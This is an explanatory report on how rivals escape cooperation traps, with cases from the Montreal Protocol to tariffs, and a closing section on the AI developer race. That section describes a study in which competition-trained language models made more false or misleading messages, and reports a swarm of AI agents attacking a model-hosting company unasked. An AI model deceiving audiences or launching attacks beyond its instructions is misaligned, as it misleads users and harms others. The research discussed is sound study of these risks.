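Giving rewards benefits even the first mutant to do it, so there is no adoption threshold, even though the early mutants are exploiting their partners. It is still beneficial when everyone does it, because a player who stops giving rewards also stops getting cooperation. In this example the habit of rewarding sustains itself, but cooperation would disappear if players stopped giving rewards.

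Akçay and Roughgarden's own model ends in less complete harmony. The game becomes something like hawk–dove, which has the same structure as chicken, and in many cases a mixture of types persists, with different pairs playing different games. According to NIMBioS's *Providing incentives to cooperate can turn swords into plowshares*, the animals in the model must be able to recognise their payoffs and react to incentives. Firms can do both, but they also need to trust that they will receive the reward.

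*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* describes a route to full harmony that passes through hawk–dove games. Its model is deliberately simple, meant to illustrate a method rather than describe any real species.

Players may also discover new options. Worden and Levin's *Evolutionary escape from the prisoners dilemma* (2007) models a game whose options mutate and compete. The game reliably changes, step by step, from a prisoner's dilemma into what biologists call byproduct mutualism, in which the act that is best for the actor also helps others. In the running dilemma, a way of cooperating that loses the cooperator half a point instead of 1 still does worse than defecting, but a version that earns the cooperator a fifth of a point beats it outright, and players who use that version keep helping their partners without any mechanism.

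Worden and Levin infer that lasting prisoner's dilemmas may be rarer than people expect, but this depends on which new options exist. Inventors could also find a cheaper way to pollute, and competitors would adopt it as readily as a harmless alternative. A mechanism may therefore do the most good by making it profitable for inventors to look for harmless alternatives.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed producers' interests

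The best-known example of such steering is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

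The treaty had a trigger much like the one for oil tankers. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt, so a country was not penalized merely for refusing to sign.

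These restrictions made it risky for manufacturers to move to a country outside the treaty, since they would lose their customers in member countries. But the restrictions were a weaker threat to China and India, which had large home markets and expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator. The original treaty allowed developing countries with low consumption a ten-year delay, but neither country joined.

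In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs that poorer members would face in giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. With this money available and trade with non-members restricted, a country could gain by joining even if it cared little about ozone.

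Substitutes then changed the producers' incentives. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had long opposed regulation, but it endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. While CFCs remained legal and cheap, customers had no reason to pay several times as much for a substitute, so a company that developed one alone risked having no buyers. Worldwide limits created a market for substitutes. Once a company had built factories to make them, it lost sales to competitors that still sold CFCs, so a strict treaty protected its investment.

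Many users found that they could do without either product. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to design processes that left nothing to clean, and some saved money. As costs fell, governments tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty by 2009.

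The treaty had some unusual advantages. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone. Cutting CFCs was therefore worthwhile for the United States, the largest consumer, whatever other countries did, as in a harmony game. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they were well placed to make the substitutes. The trade restrictions, the fund and the substitutes arrived within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

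Not everyone's interests changed. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Investigators found small factories there making foam with CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. Some foam makers still had a reason to use CFCs even though DuPont no longer did, so the treaty still needed monitoring decades after its main success.

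Many of the first substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut these too. American companies with newer refrigerants to sell backed the change, much as DuPont had backed limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from replacing them.

### Tariff cuts that build support for more

Richard Baldwin, who proposed the domino theory of trade blocs, also argued that trade negotiations can change interests within each country. He called this the juggernaut effect in 1994 and later modeled it formally with Frédéric Robert-Nicoud.

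Suppose a country's exporters have 60 points of political influence and the manufacturers that compete with imports have 50. If the government sets tariffs without negotiating with other countries, exporters have little reason to lobby about them, and the manufacturers get the protection they want. In reciprocal negotiations, exporters can win lower tariffs abroad only if tariffs at home also fall, so they lobby for cuts and win by 60 to 50. The cuts then help exporters expand and force some protected factories to close. If that moves 10 points of influence from the manufacturers to the exporters, the exporters lead by 70 to 40 going into the next negotiation.

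Each cut therefore makes the next one easier to pass, which may help explain why tariffs fell for half a century. Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate that the average tariff of the main trading countries was about 22% in 1947. It was below 5% by the end of the 1990s.

But the exporters' 70 points count only while they believe that higher tariffs at home will reduce their sales abroad. If they stop believing this, or someone compensates them for the loss, the 40 points on the other side again face little opposition.

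In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and then a series of tariffs on most goods from China. China retaliated, and American farmers lost sales. According to the argument, they should have become a powerful lobby for ending the dispute. But the government promised them up to $28 billion in aid over two years, which eased the pressure. The next president came from the other party but kept most of the tariffs on China, and in 2024 raised the one on electric cars to 100%.

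*Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that the tariffs did not noticeably raise employment in the industries they protected, while foreign retaliation reduced employment, mostly in farming. Yet people in the places the tariffs were meant to protect became more likely to vote for the president who introduced them. Baldwin's argument assumes that protected industries lose influence as they shrink, but after a factory closes, its former workers can still vote even if its owners stop lobbying.

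The increases of 2025 were much larger. In April the United States announced a tariff of at least 10% on most imports, with higher rates for many countries. The American tariff on Chinese goods briefly rose to 145%, and China's tariff on American goods rose to 125%. By the end of the year, the Budget Lab at Yale put the average American tariff at around 17%, up from about 2.4% at the start of the year and the highest since the 1930s.

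Most trading partners did not retaliate on a similar scale. The European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. American exporters to Europe therefore stood to gain from a policy that, on Baldwin's account, should have cost them sales. China retaliated by restricting rare earth exports and buying fewer American soybeans, and it won a partial reduction in American tariffs. The contrast supports Baldwin's view of why reciprocity matters, but it also shows that reciprocity's effect depends on other countries' willingness to enforce it.

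In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorise them. Small importers were among those who brought the case. The president quickly announced a temporary general tariff under a different law, and the tariffs on steel and cars stayed in place. Several of the powers that presidents have used to raise tariffs since 2018 come from the trade acts of 1962 and 1974, which Congress passed largely so that presidents could negotiate tariff cuts.

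This reversal is only partial. Most other countries have kept their tariffs low towards one another, and some have responded to the loss of American sales by seeking new partners. The European Union and India, for example, concluded a trade agreement in January 2026 after nearly two decades of on-and-off talks. But if tariff cutting works like a juggernaut, it should be hardest to stop after seventy years, and a president reversed it within months in the country that did most to start it. Decades of tariff cuts had changed many firms' interests, but the government could still raise tariffs again.

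### The day-care fine

A mechanism can also change people's motives for the worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to wait with them. For four weeks, the researchers only counted the late arrivals. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late.

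After six centres introduced a fine, the number of late parents there rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. It did not rise in the four centres without a fine. After twelve weeks the six centres abolished the fine, but just as many parents kept arriving late.

One explanation is that the fine replaced guilt with a price. Suppose that arriving late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, and that the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting feels as bad as losing 20. The parent arrives on time. If paying a fine of 10 shekels removes the guilt, the parent comes late, because the fine is less than the 15 shekels that lateness is worth. When the fine ends, the parent keeps coming late unless the guilt returns. A fine of 16 shekels would have made this parent punctual again, but only for as long as it lasted.

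Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation that does not involve guilt. The parents' original contract did not say what would happen if they were late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually refuse to look after their child. In this explanation, parents inferred from the small fine that nothing so serious would happen, and they still believed this after the fine was abolished. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and it followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended.

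The second explanation is more worrying for rivals because it applies even to those who feel no guilt. Fish farmers without a written pact may keep their filters on because they don't know how angry their neighbours would be if they stopped. Once a pact sets the penalty at $200 a month, they know they can switch the filters off and still come out $99 ahead.

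## Cooperation within groups and rivalry between them

A mechanism can keep its members cooperating for decades without ending the rivalry that led them to join it, because they may go on to compete as a group against other groups. The objection to competing out of a trap then runs as follows:

1. A mechanism spreads because its members do better than outsiders.
2. It can give them that advantage only while there are outsiders.
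3. As it spreads, the competing groups get larger, but they go on competing.
4. If one group eventually takes in everyone, no competition remains to favour good rules over bad ones.

How far this is true depends on where the members' advantage comes from. Suppose a trading pact works like the mechanism in the adoption model, with no leakage and a net cost of 0.2 points. Members get 2 points from meeting each other, and any other meeting yields 1 point. A raiding pact has the same net cost, but its members gain nothing extra from one another and take 1 point from every outsider they meet.

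| Share of firms that have joined | Trading pact: member | Trading pact: outsider | Raiding pact: member | Raiding pact: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1.8 | none left | 0.8 | none left |

The raiding pact is easier to start because firms benefit from joining it from the first day, while joining the trading pact is beneficial only once it passes its 20% threshold. But the raiders' gains shrink as fewer outsiders remain. Once every firm has joined, each gets 0.8 points, less than before the pact existed. Nobody leaves, because a firm that left alone would lose its 1 point in every meeting. Many real mechanisms combine both sources of gain. Nordhaus's climate club, for example, reduces climate damage and collects tariffs from outsiders.

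Combining rivals into larger blocs can reduce the total they spend on competing. In Tullock's contest for a prize worth 100, ten rivals spend 90 in total, while two blocs of five, each acting as one, spend only 50. But larger rivals may also compete for a larger prize. If beating the only other bloc were worth 200, the two blocs would spend 100 in total, more than the ten separate rivals.

Larger societies also don't seem to fight more indiscriminately. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no evidence that a society's size or centralisation was related to how selectively it killed. However, a society with a larger army can still kill far more people without being less selective.

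### How altruism and hostility can evolve together

Many people make sacrifices for their own group and are hostile to outsiders. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) uses simulations of early human foragers to examine whether each trait might depend on the other. Each simulated person is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them. Children inherit both traits from their parents.

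There are 20 groups of 26 people. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares equally, so she gets back less than a tenth of what she gives up. If everyone in the group is altruistic, each person gains 0.01 overall.

Each group also meets another group once a generation. In a peaceful meeting, every tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant person in the other group, for a total of 0.026 if everyone in that group is tolerant. Peace with another group can therefore be worth more than twice as much as altruism within one's own group.

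Meetings are more likely to turn hostile when either group has more hostile members. Only people who are both hostile and altruistic will fight, because the others will not risk their lives for the group. The probability that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters.

Under the rules in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, a hostile meeting between a group that is 80% fighters and one that is 50% fighters leads to war 30% of the time. The stronger group has a 65% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Either way, each fighter on both sides has a 14% chance of dying. If the stronger group wins, 75% of the survivors on the losing side also die, and the winners' children replace them.

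Fighters, who are both altruistic and hostile to outsiders, would have more children on average if they became selfish, tolerant or both. They still spread, because groups with many fighters take over the territory of groups with few. Neither altruism nor hostility would survive alone. Altruists who don't fight lose out to free-riders, and hostile people who aren't altruistic miss the benefits of peaceful exchange and gain nothing in return.

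Over very long runs, the population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of people are fighters and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. In the peaceful one, the figures are 4% and 24%. In the warlike condition, war kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of an estimate that Choi and Bowles cite for real early societies, so their result doesn't require an implausible amount of killing. The change from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

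This result supports the objection, because the peaceful population has few altruists. In this model, ending the hostility also ends the pressure that favoured generosity. But tolerant people still trade with other groups because they personally gain from it. This problem is therefore less of a threat to a mechanism that makes cooperating each member's best reply, as a contract can, than to one that relies on members' willingness to make sacrifices.

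Wars are most common when 40% to 70% of people are fighters. Above 70%, groups tend to be evenly matched and avoid fighting, but most of their meetings are still hostile, so they miss the gains from exchange. Larger groups and more migration between groups reduce the number of fighters and the deaths from war by making the groups more alike.

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence of genes for these traits, and that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* also shows that wars can arise without altruism, when individuals each pursue their own interests. If that model is right, making people more tolerant of outsiders would not prevent wars that participants expect to profit from.

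### War and the growth of large states

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) uses similar reasoning to model where and when large states arose in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. In the model, regions randomly gain and lose "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. War favours states with more of these traits, and it intensifies as military technology spreads from the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where nomads developed mounted warfare.

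The model accounted for up to 65% of the variation in how long regions spent under large states. Turchin writes in *How Do You Eat an Elephant?* that when the model included only geography and the spread of agriculture, the simulated history looked very little like the real one. In *Math explains history II*, he describes agriculture as necessary for large societies but far from sufficient.

Russell Thomas, then at George Mason University, criticised the model in *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?* (2013). He argued that the model's warfare could equally represent migration, colonisation or any other kind of expansion, and that its "ultrasocial" traits could represent any resource that makes a region powerful. He also pointed to evidence that elites in the Late Bronze Age Near East first adopted chariots for prestige and only later made much military use of them,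 so cause and effect may be reversed, with large societies coming before the technology.

Later work by Turchin and his colleagues partly answers this last point. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) found that a state's population, territory and quality of government played no major role in predicting advances in military technology. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) found that the two factors in its title predict where large societies evolved. But distance from the steppe may also reflect other influences, such as trade routes. Turchin said he still had to investigate how trade routes affected the growth of empires.

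Another model fits the record almost as well with a different mechanism. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, reports that his earlier model, based on population growth and competition among warriors, accounted for 60% of the variation. He criticises the 2013 model for starting military pressure across the whole steppe in 1500 BCE, centuries too early, and for creating thousands of small, short-lived states absent from the historical record. The 2013 model also missed the sharp growth in the size of states after 600 BCE.

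There is also little independent evidence. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of work that applies mathematical models to history, found sixteen works on how social complexity evolved. Eight were quantitative, and six of those drew on Seshat, a historical database that Turchin co-founded.

In Bennett's newer model, strong rivals, unproductive land or the limits of its supply lines can stop a state from expanding before it has conquered everyone, but its warrior class keeps growing. Once the warriors in any region reach 85% of the number that region can support, the state splits into two, and the halves fight each other.

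We would expect this if the objection were right, since the warriors cooperate while there is land to take and then fight over what they have. But Bennett took this rule from an existing theory and built it into the model. The model's fit suggests that the rule is compatible with history, but other explanations remain possible. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies shrank because they failed to develop institutions for controlling larger areas. *A Simple Model of the Rise and Fall of Civilizations* (Nyman, Ormerod and Bentley, 2023) suggests that the same processes of innovation both create and dissolve states.

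### When easier coordination hurts the public

Every tool that helps rivals escape a trap can also help them exploit someone else. Suppose the two players in this report's prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point compared with mutual defection, but their customers lose 3. The contract that made cooperation the best choice works just as well for this cartel. It now requires a seller who cuts prices to compensate the other. The public is better off if the sellers keep competing on price, so courts have a good reason to refuse to enforce such contracts.

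In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gives examples of people who cooperate with one another but do greater harm to outsiders, including cartels, voters who sell their votes, and citizens who make sacrifices for a country waging an aggressive war. He argues that a group defecting against a larger group is a harder problem for designers than an individual defecting against a group. In remarks quoted in *Vitalik Buterin on Nathan Schneider on the limits*, he says that more coordination can only be good between two people but can do harm once there are three.

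Vote-selling shows how cheap this kind of coordination can be. Suppose a policy would cost each of a thousand voters $10, and each thinks their vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result. Each voter then expects to lose only 10 cents by selling their vote, so a briber can buy a majority for a little over $50 and impose a total loss of $10,000 on the voters. A secret ballot makes this much harder because the briber can't check how anyone voted.

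Harmful coordination can be difficult to recognise from conduct alone. In one of Buterin's examples, independent sellers charge between $5 and $10 for a product, depending on their costs, while a cartel charges between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 could come from either. A law against charging more than $8 would punish honest sellers with high costs, so he prefers a law against the cartel agreement itself.

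Buterin also thinks designers can make harmful agreements harder without preventing useful ones. The companies that process transactions for a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, can easily agree on a routine technical change. An attack on the system is much riskier to organise because any company or employee might expose it, and rewards for whistleblowers increase that risk. But refusing to enforce a cartel's agreement in court may not be enough, because the smart contracts that let strangers cooperate without a court could also enforce the cartel's agreement.

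### When everyone shares the same harm

Competition between groups can favour good institutions only if the groups bear the results of their own choices. If there were a hundred lakes like the one in Alexander's example, farms on a lake with a binding pact would make money, and farms on a fully polluted lake would not. Farmers on the polluted lakes could see the difference and copy the pact, or they would go out of business and leave the market to farms on lakes that had one.

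Climate change resembles the case with only one lake, because there is no better-run planet that we could copy or that would replace us if we failed. Mowshowitz's reassurance that a very harsh system eventually gives way to a less depleted one also holds only if something survives outside the system.

Choosing cooperative partners doesn't protect anyone from a global harm either, for the same reason that refusing to trade with Mike wouldn't make his water dirtier. Even if countries that cut their emissions trade only with each other, they still share an atmosphere with everyone else.

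Rival groups can still learn from each other's experiments. A country that taxes carbon can show others what the tax costs and whether voters accept it. But its climate depends mostly on other countries' emissions, so its experience will make the tax look less worthwhile than it would be if everyone adopted it.

### A single authority for the world

Alexander's answer was a single dominant power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, examines a more general version of this idea, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

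Bostrom also imagines a singleton that arises from a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can check that others do too, it may be in everyone else's interest to adopt it. The singleton is then a coordination mechanism that all its competitors have adopted.

A singleton could prevent arms races and stop rival colonists from using up the resources of space in a rush to claim them. It could also change which behavior succeeds, so that competition no longer eliminates things people value. But, as Bostrom points out, a mistake by a singleton affects everyone.

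In a world of many states, a badly governed state may lose ground to rivals, lose people through emigration, face foreign intervention or learn from more successful neighbours. A singleton has no other states around it, so none of this can happen to it. Advanced surveillance and other security technology might also protect it from internal opponents forever.

Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming ruinous in a given century. With ten independent governments, one will become ruinous on average, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. With a single world government, the average rate of failure is the same, but the chance that everyone lives under a ruinous government at once is 10%.

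Rivalry between ten governments could also ruin everyone. If it brought a 15% chance of a catastrophic war that century, the world government would look safer, provided that people could later recover from bad rule. If they couldn't, a 10% risk of bad rule each century would grow to about 65% over ten centuries. The case for a singleton therefore depends heavily on whether people could remove a bad one.

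Competition might continue inside a singleton, because majorities could keep forming to redivide its resources, as in Nordhaus's example of three regions. Buterin thinks this instability may explain why politics never reaches a final settlement. A singleton that ended all such contests would be more stable, but harder to replace if it governed badly.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into city-states, nations and international organisations. But if war drove much of that growth, the trend gives little reason to expect the last steps to be peaceful. He warns that trying to create a singleton by force could do great harm.

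### How cooperation could outlast the outsiders

A mechanism can remain valuable after everyone has joined if its members gain by producing more. At full membership, each member of the trading pact gets 1.8 points, while each member of the raiding pact gets 0.8. Designers can test a proposal by working out what members would get if there were no outsiders left to tax, exclude or defeat.

Large states had some productive advantages of this kind. Bennett found that the population record before 1000 CE fits the assumption that farmland in large states supported about 12 people per square kilometre, compared with 4 elsewhere. He suggests that states benefited from shared infrastructure and better farming methods, but also from better defence, which is valuable only if someone might attack. The larger populations also supplied more warriors for conquest. Productive gains therefore reduce rivalry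 between groups only if they can't easily be turned into military advantages, or if defence is easy enough to make conquest not worth attempting.

Open membership can eliminate the outside group, but only if existing members want newcomers and outsiders can meet the terms. When the trading pact grows from half of firms to all of them, each member's payoff rises from 1.3 to 1.8 points. The same growth in the raiding pact lowers each member's payoff from 1.3 to 0.8, so the raiders have reason to close it to newcomers. Members who care mainly about staying ahead may want to close even a productive pact.

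A universal institution can also survive by ensuring that members would be worse off if they left. Members can make this comparison even when nobody is outside. A firm that left the universal trading pact would get 1 point instead of 1.8. The Montreal Protocol still gives its members a similar reason to stay, although every country in the United Nations has joined.

Keeping members in the pact is harder when the benefits reach everyone. If a firm that left the trading pact still enjoyed all the benefits of the others' cooperation, it would get 2 points, and the members would have to penalise it by more than 0.2 points to keep it in. The penalty works only if the members can detect cheating, are willing to pay for enforcement, and are not too afraid of the firm's power to penalise it.

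Members must also be unable to gain by turning on one another. In the trading pact, cooperating with a partner is worth 1 point more than an ordinary meeting. If a majority could take more than 1 point per meeting from each member of the minority, it would gain by expelling and robbing the minority, and there would be outsiders again. Rules that protect minorities can prevent this only if the majority cannot easily change or ignore them.

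A universal mechanism also needs a way to correct its mistakes without outside pressure. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different kinds of society within itself, which would let people compare them. Such comparisons would help with local policies, but less with rules that must be the same everywhere.

Members may be able to leave and start again. After a hostile takeover of the Steem blockchain, its users copied the system to create a new one, Hive, and deleted most of the coins used to vote for the takeover. But nobody can copy the atmosphere, so people under a bad global climate authority would need the power to replace its leaders.

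## The race between AI developers as a test case

Companies that build advanced AI compete for customers, investors and staff, and a company that spends longer making a model safe gives its rivals time to overtake it. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several of these companies publicly agreed that the race needed to slow down, and some made promises about it. Those promises are a test of whether a voluntary mechanism can spread among real rivals. Researchers had modelled this race years earlier, and their models help explain which promises were easy to keep.

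### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e points if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here, e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

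Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

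s = µ/(en),

unless µ is at least en, in which case every team chooses full safety. Extra teams make this race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

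| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity ½ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. When every team knows how strong all the teams are, the strongest always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of ½, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The runner-up could catch up only by lowering its own safety to 0.3. Winning would then be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win.

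Adding teams can reduce the danger. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (µ at 5) and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster at enmity ½ is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The race model does not allow a team to make its own safety depend on another team's, yet this possibility matters most for a coordination mechanism.

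### Commitments that depend on the other side

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds that possibility. In its model, two teams race for a prize of 10,000, which takes a safe team about a hundred rounds to reach. A team that skips precautions works faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example) but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. The table gives a team's approximate earnings per round, omitting some small costs and income along the way.

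| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 |

When the risk is 20%, both teams earn more by taking it. At 50%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, they are in a stag hunt, where a team should be safe only if it is more than 82% sure that the other team will be too. Han and colleagues find that when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, teams would be better off if both were safe, but they tend to be unsafe.

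Punishing every unsafe team would help in that range, but it could also stop teams from taking the risks that are worth taking at 20%. So Han and colleagues let teams commit to safety before they start. The commitment takes effect only if both sides make it. A team that refuses faces no penalty, but if a team commits and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow its work.

At intermediate risks, the most successful strategy is to commit, stay safe with a partner who also commits, punish cheaters, and take risks against everyone else. At a 50% risk of disaster, a team using this strategy earns 50 against another team using it. Against a team that refuses to commit, both earn 37.5. Apart from whatever it gives up to make or enforce the commitment, a team loses nothing by adopting the strategy before others do. However, when punishment is too weak, some teams commit and then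 cheat.

The case against over-regulation depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. That may be realistic for a failed product. If the disaster also harmed the public, a 20% risk could be far too high even though both teams would choose to take it.

### Models trained to please an audience

Teams in both models know when they are taking a risk, but competition can also produce harm that nobody chose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of twenty characters, who picked the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons. They also told Qwen and Llama to stay truthful.

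The table shows some results from the version that used the audience's reasons.

| Task and writer | Contests won against the untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

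El and Zou found that harmful behaviour increased in nine of their ten comparisons, which also covered populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe conduct. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The trained Llama's pitches were also more persuasive to people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

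Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and Llama became more accurate on social media. The abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method.

The simulated customers could not return a watch case or warn others about it, so the writers competed without any penalty for misleading them. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, selecting language models by their results favoured cooperative ones once contracts were available. A company that trains its models on users' approval may therefore need a separate way to find and penalise false claims, even if nobody at the company wants to deceive users.

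### What caution costs and earns

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

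Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so rivals could not simply sign the kind of mutual commitment that Han and colleagues describe.

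His long-term strategy is very close to competing out of a trap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls it a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect.

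In the adoption model, whether rivals follow in adopting a practice depends on what it costs, how much a lone adopter gains from it, how much outsiders gain without adopting it, and what they lose by staying out.

A developer that slows down can lose much of its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also quotes Amodei's estimate that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

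A lone adopter gets some benefit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used a later delay to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But rivals get much of the benefit without adopting the mechanism themselves. They can copy any safety methods that Anthropic publishes, they face a lower risk of disaster, and they have more time to catch up. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

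Some invented numbers show why the two kinds of promise might fare differently. Suppose a company loses 0.3 points by admitting evaluators and gains 0.35 in recruits and trust. It should admit them even if no rival does. Now suppose a company loses 0.5 points by agreeing to a long delay and gains 0.1, while companies that refuse still get 80% of the benefit the delay brings to members. The company would be better off refusing, even if every other company had agreed. If refusing also carried a penalty that grew with membership, reaching 1 point when every company had joined, a company would be better off agreeing once a third had joined.

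Anthropic's choices fit this pattern. On 30 November Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference may partly reflect how long a company can wait without falling too far behind rivals that don't have to, though Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and says Anthropic may extend it.

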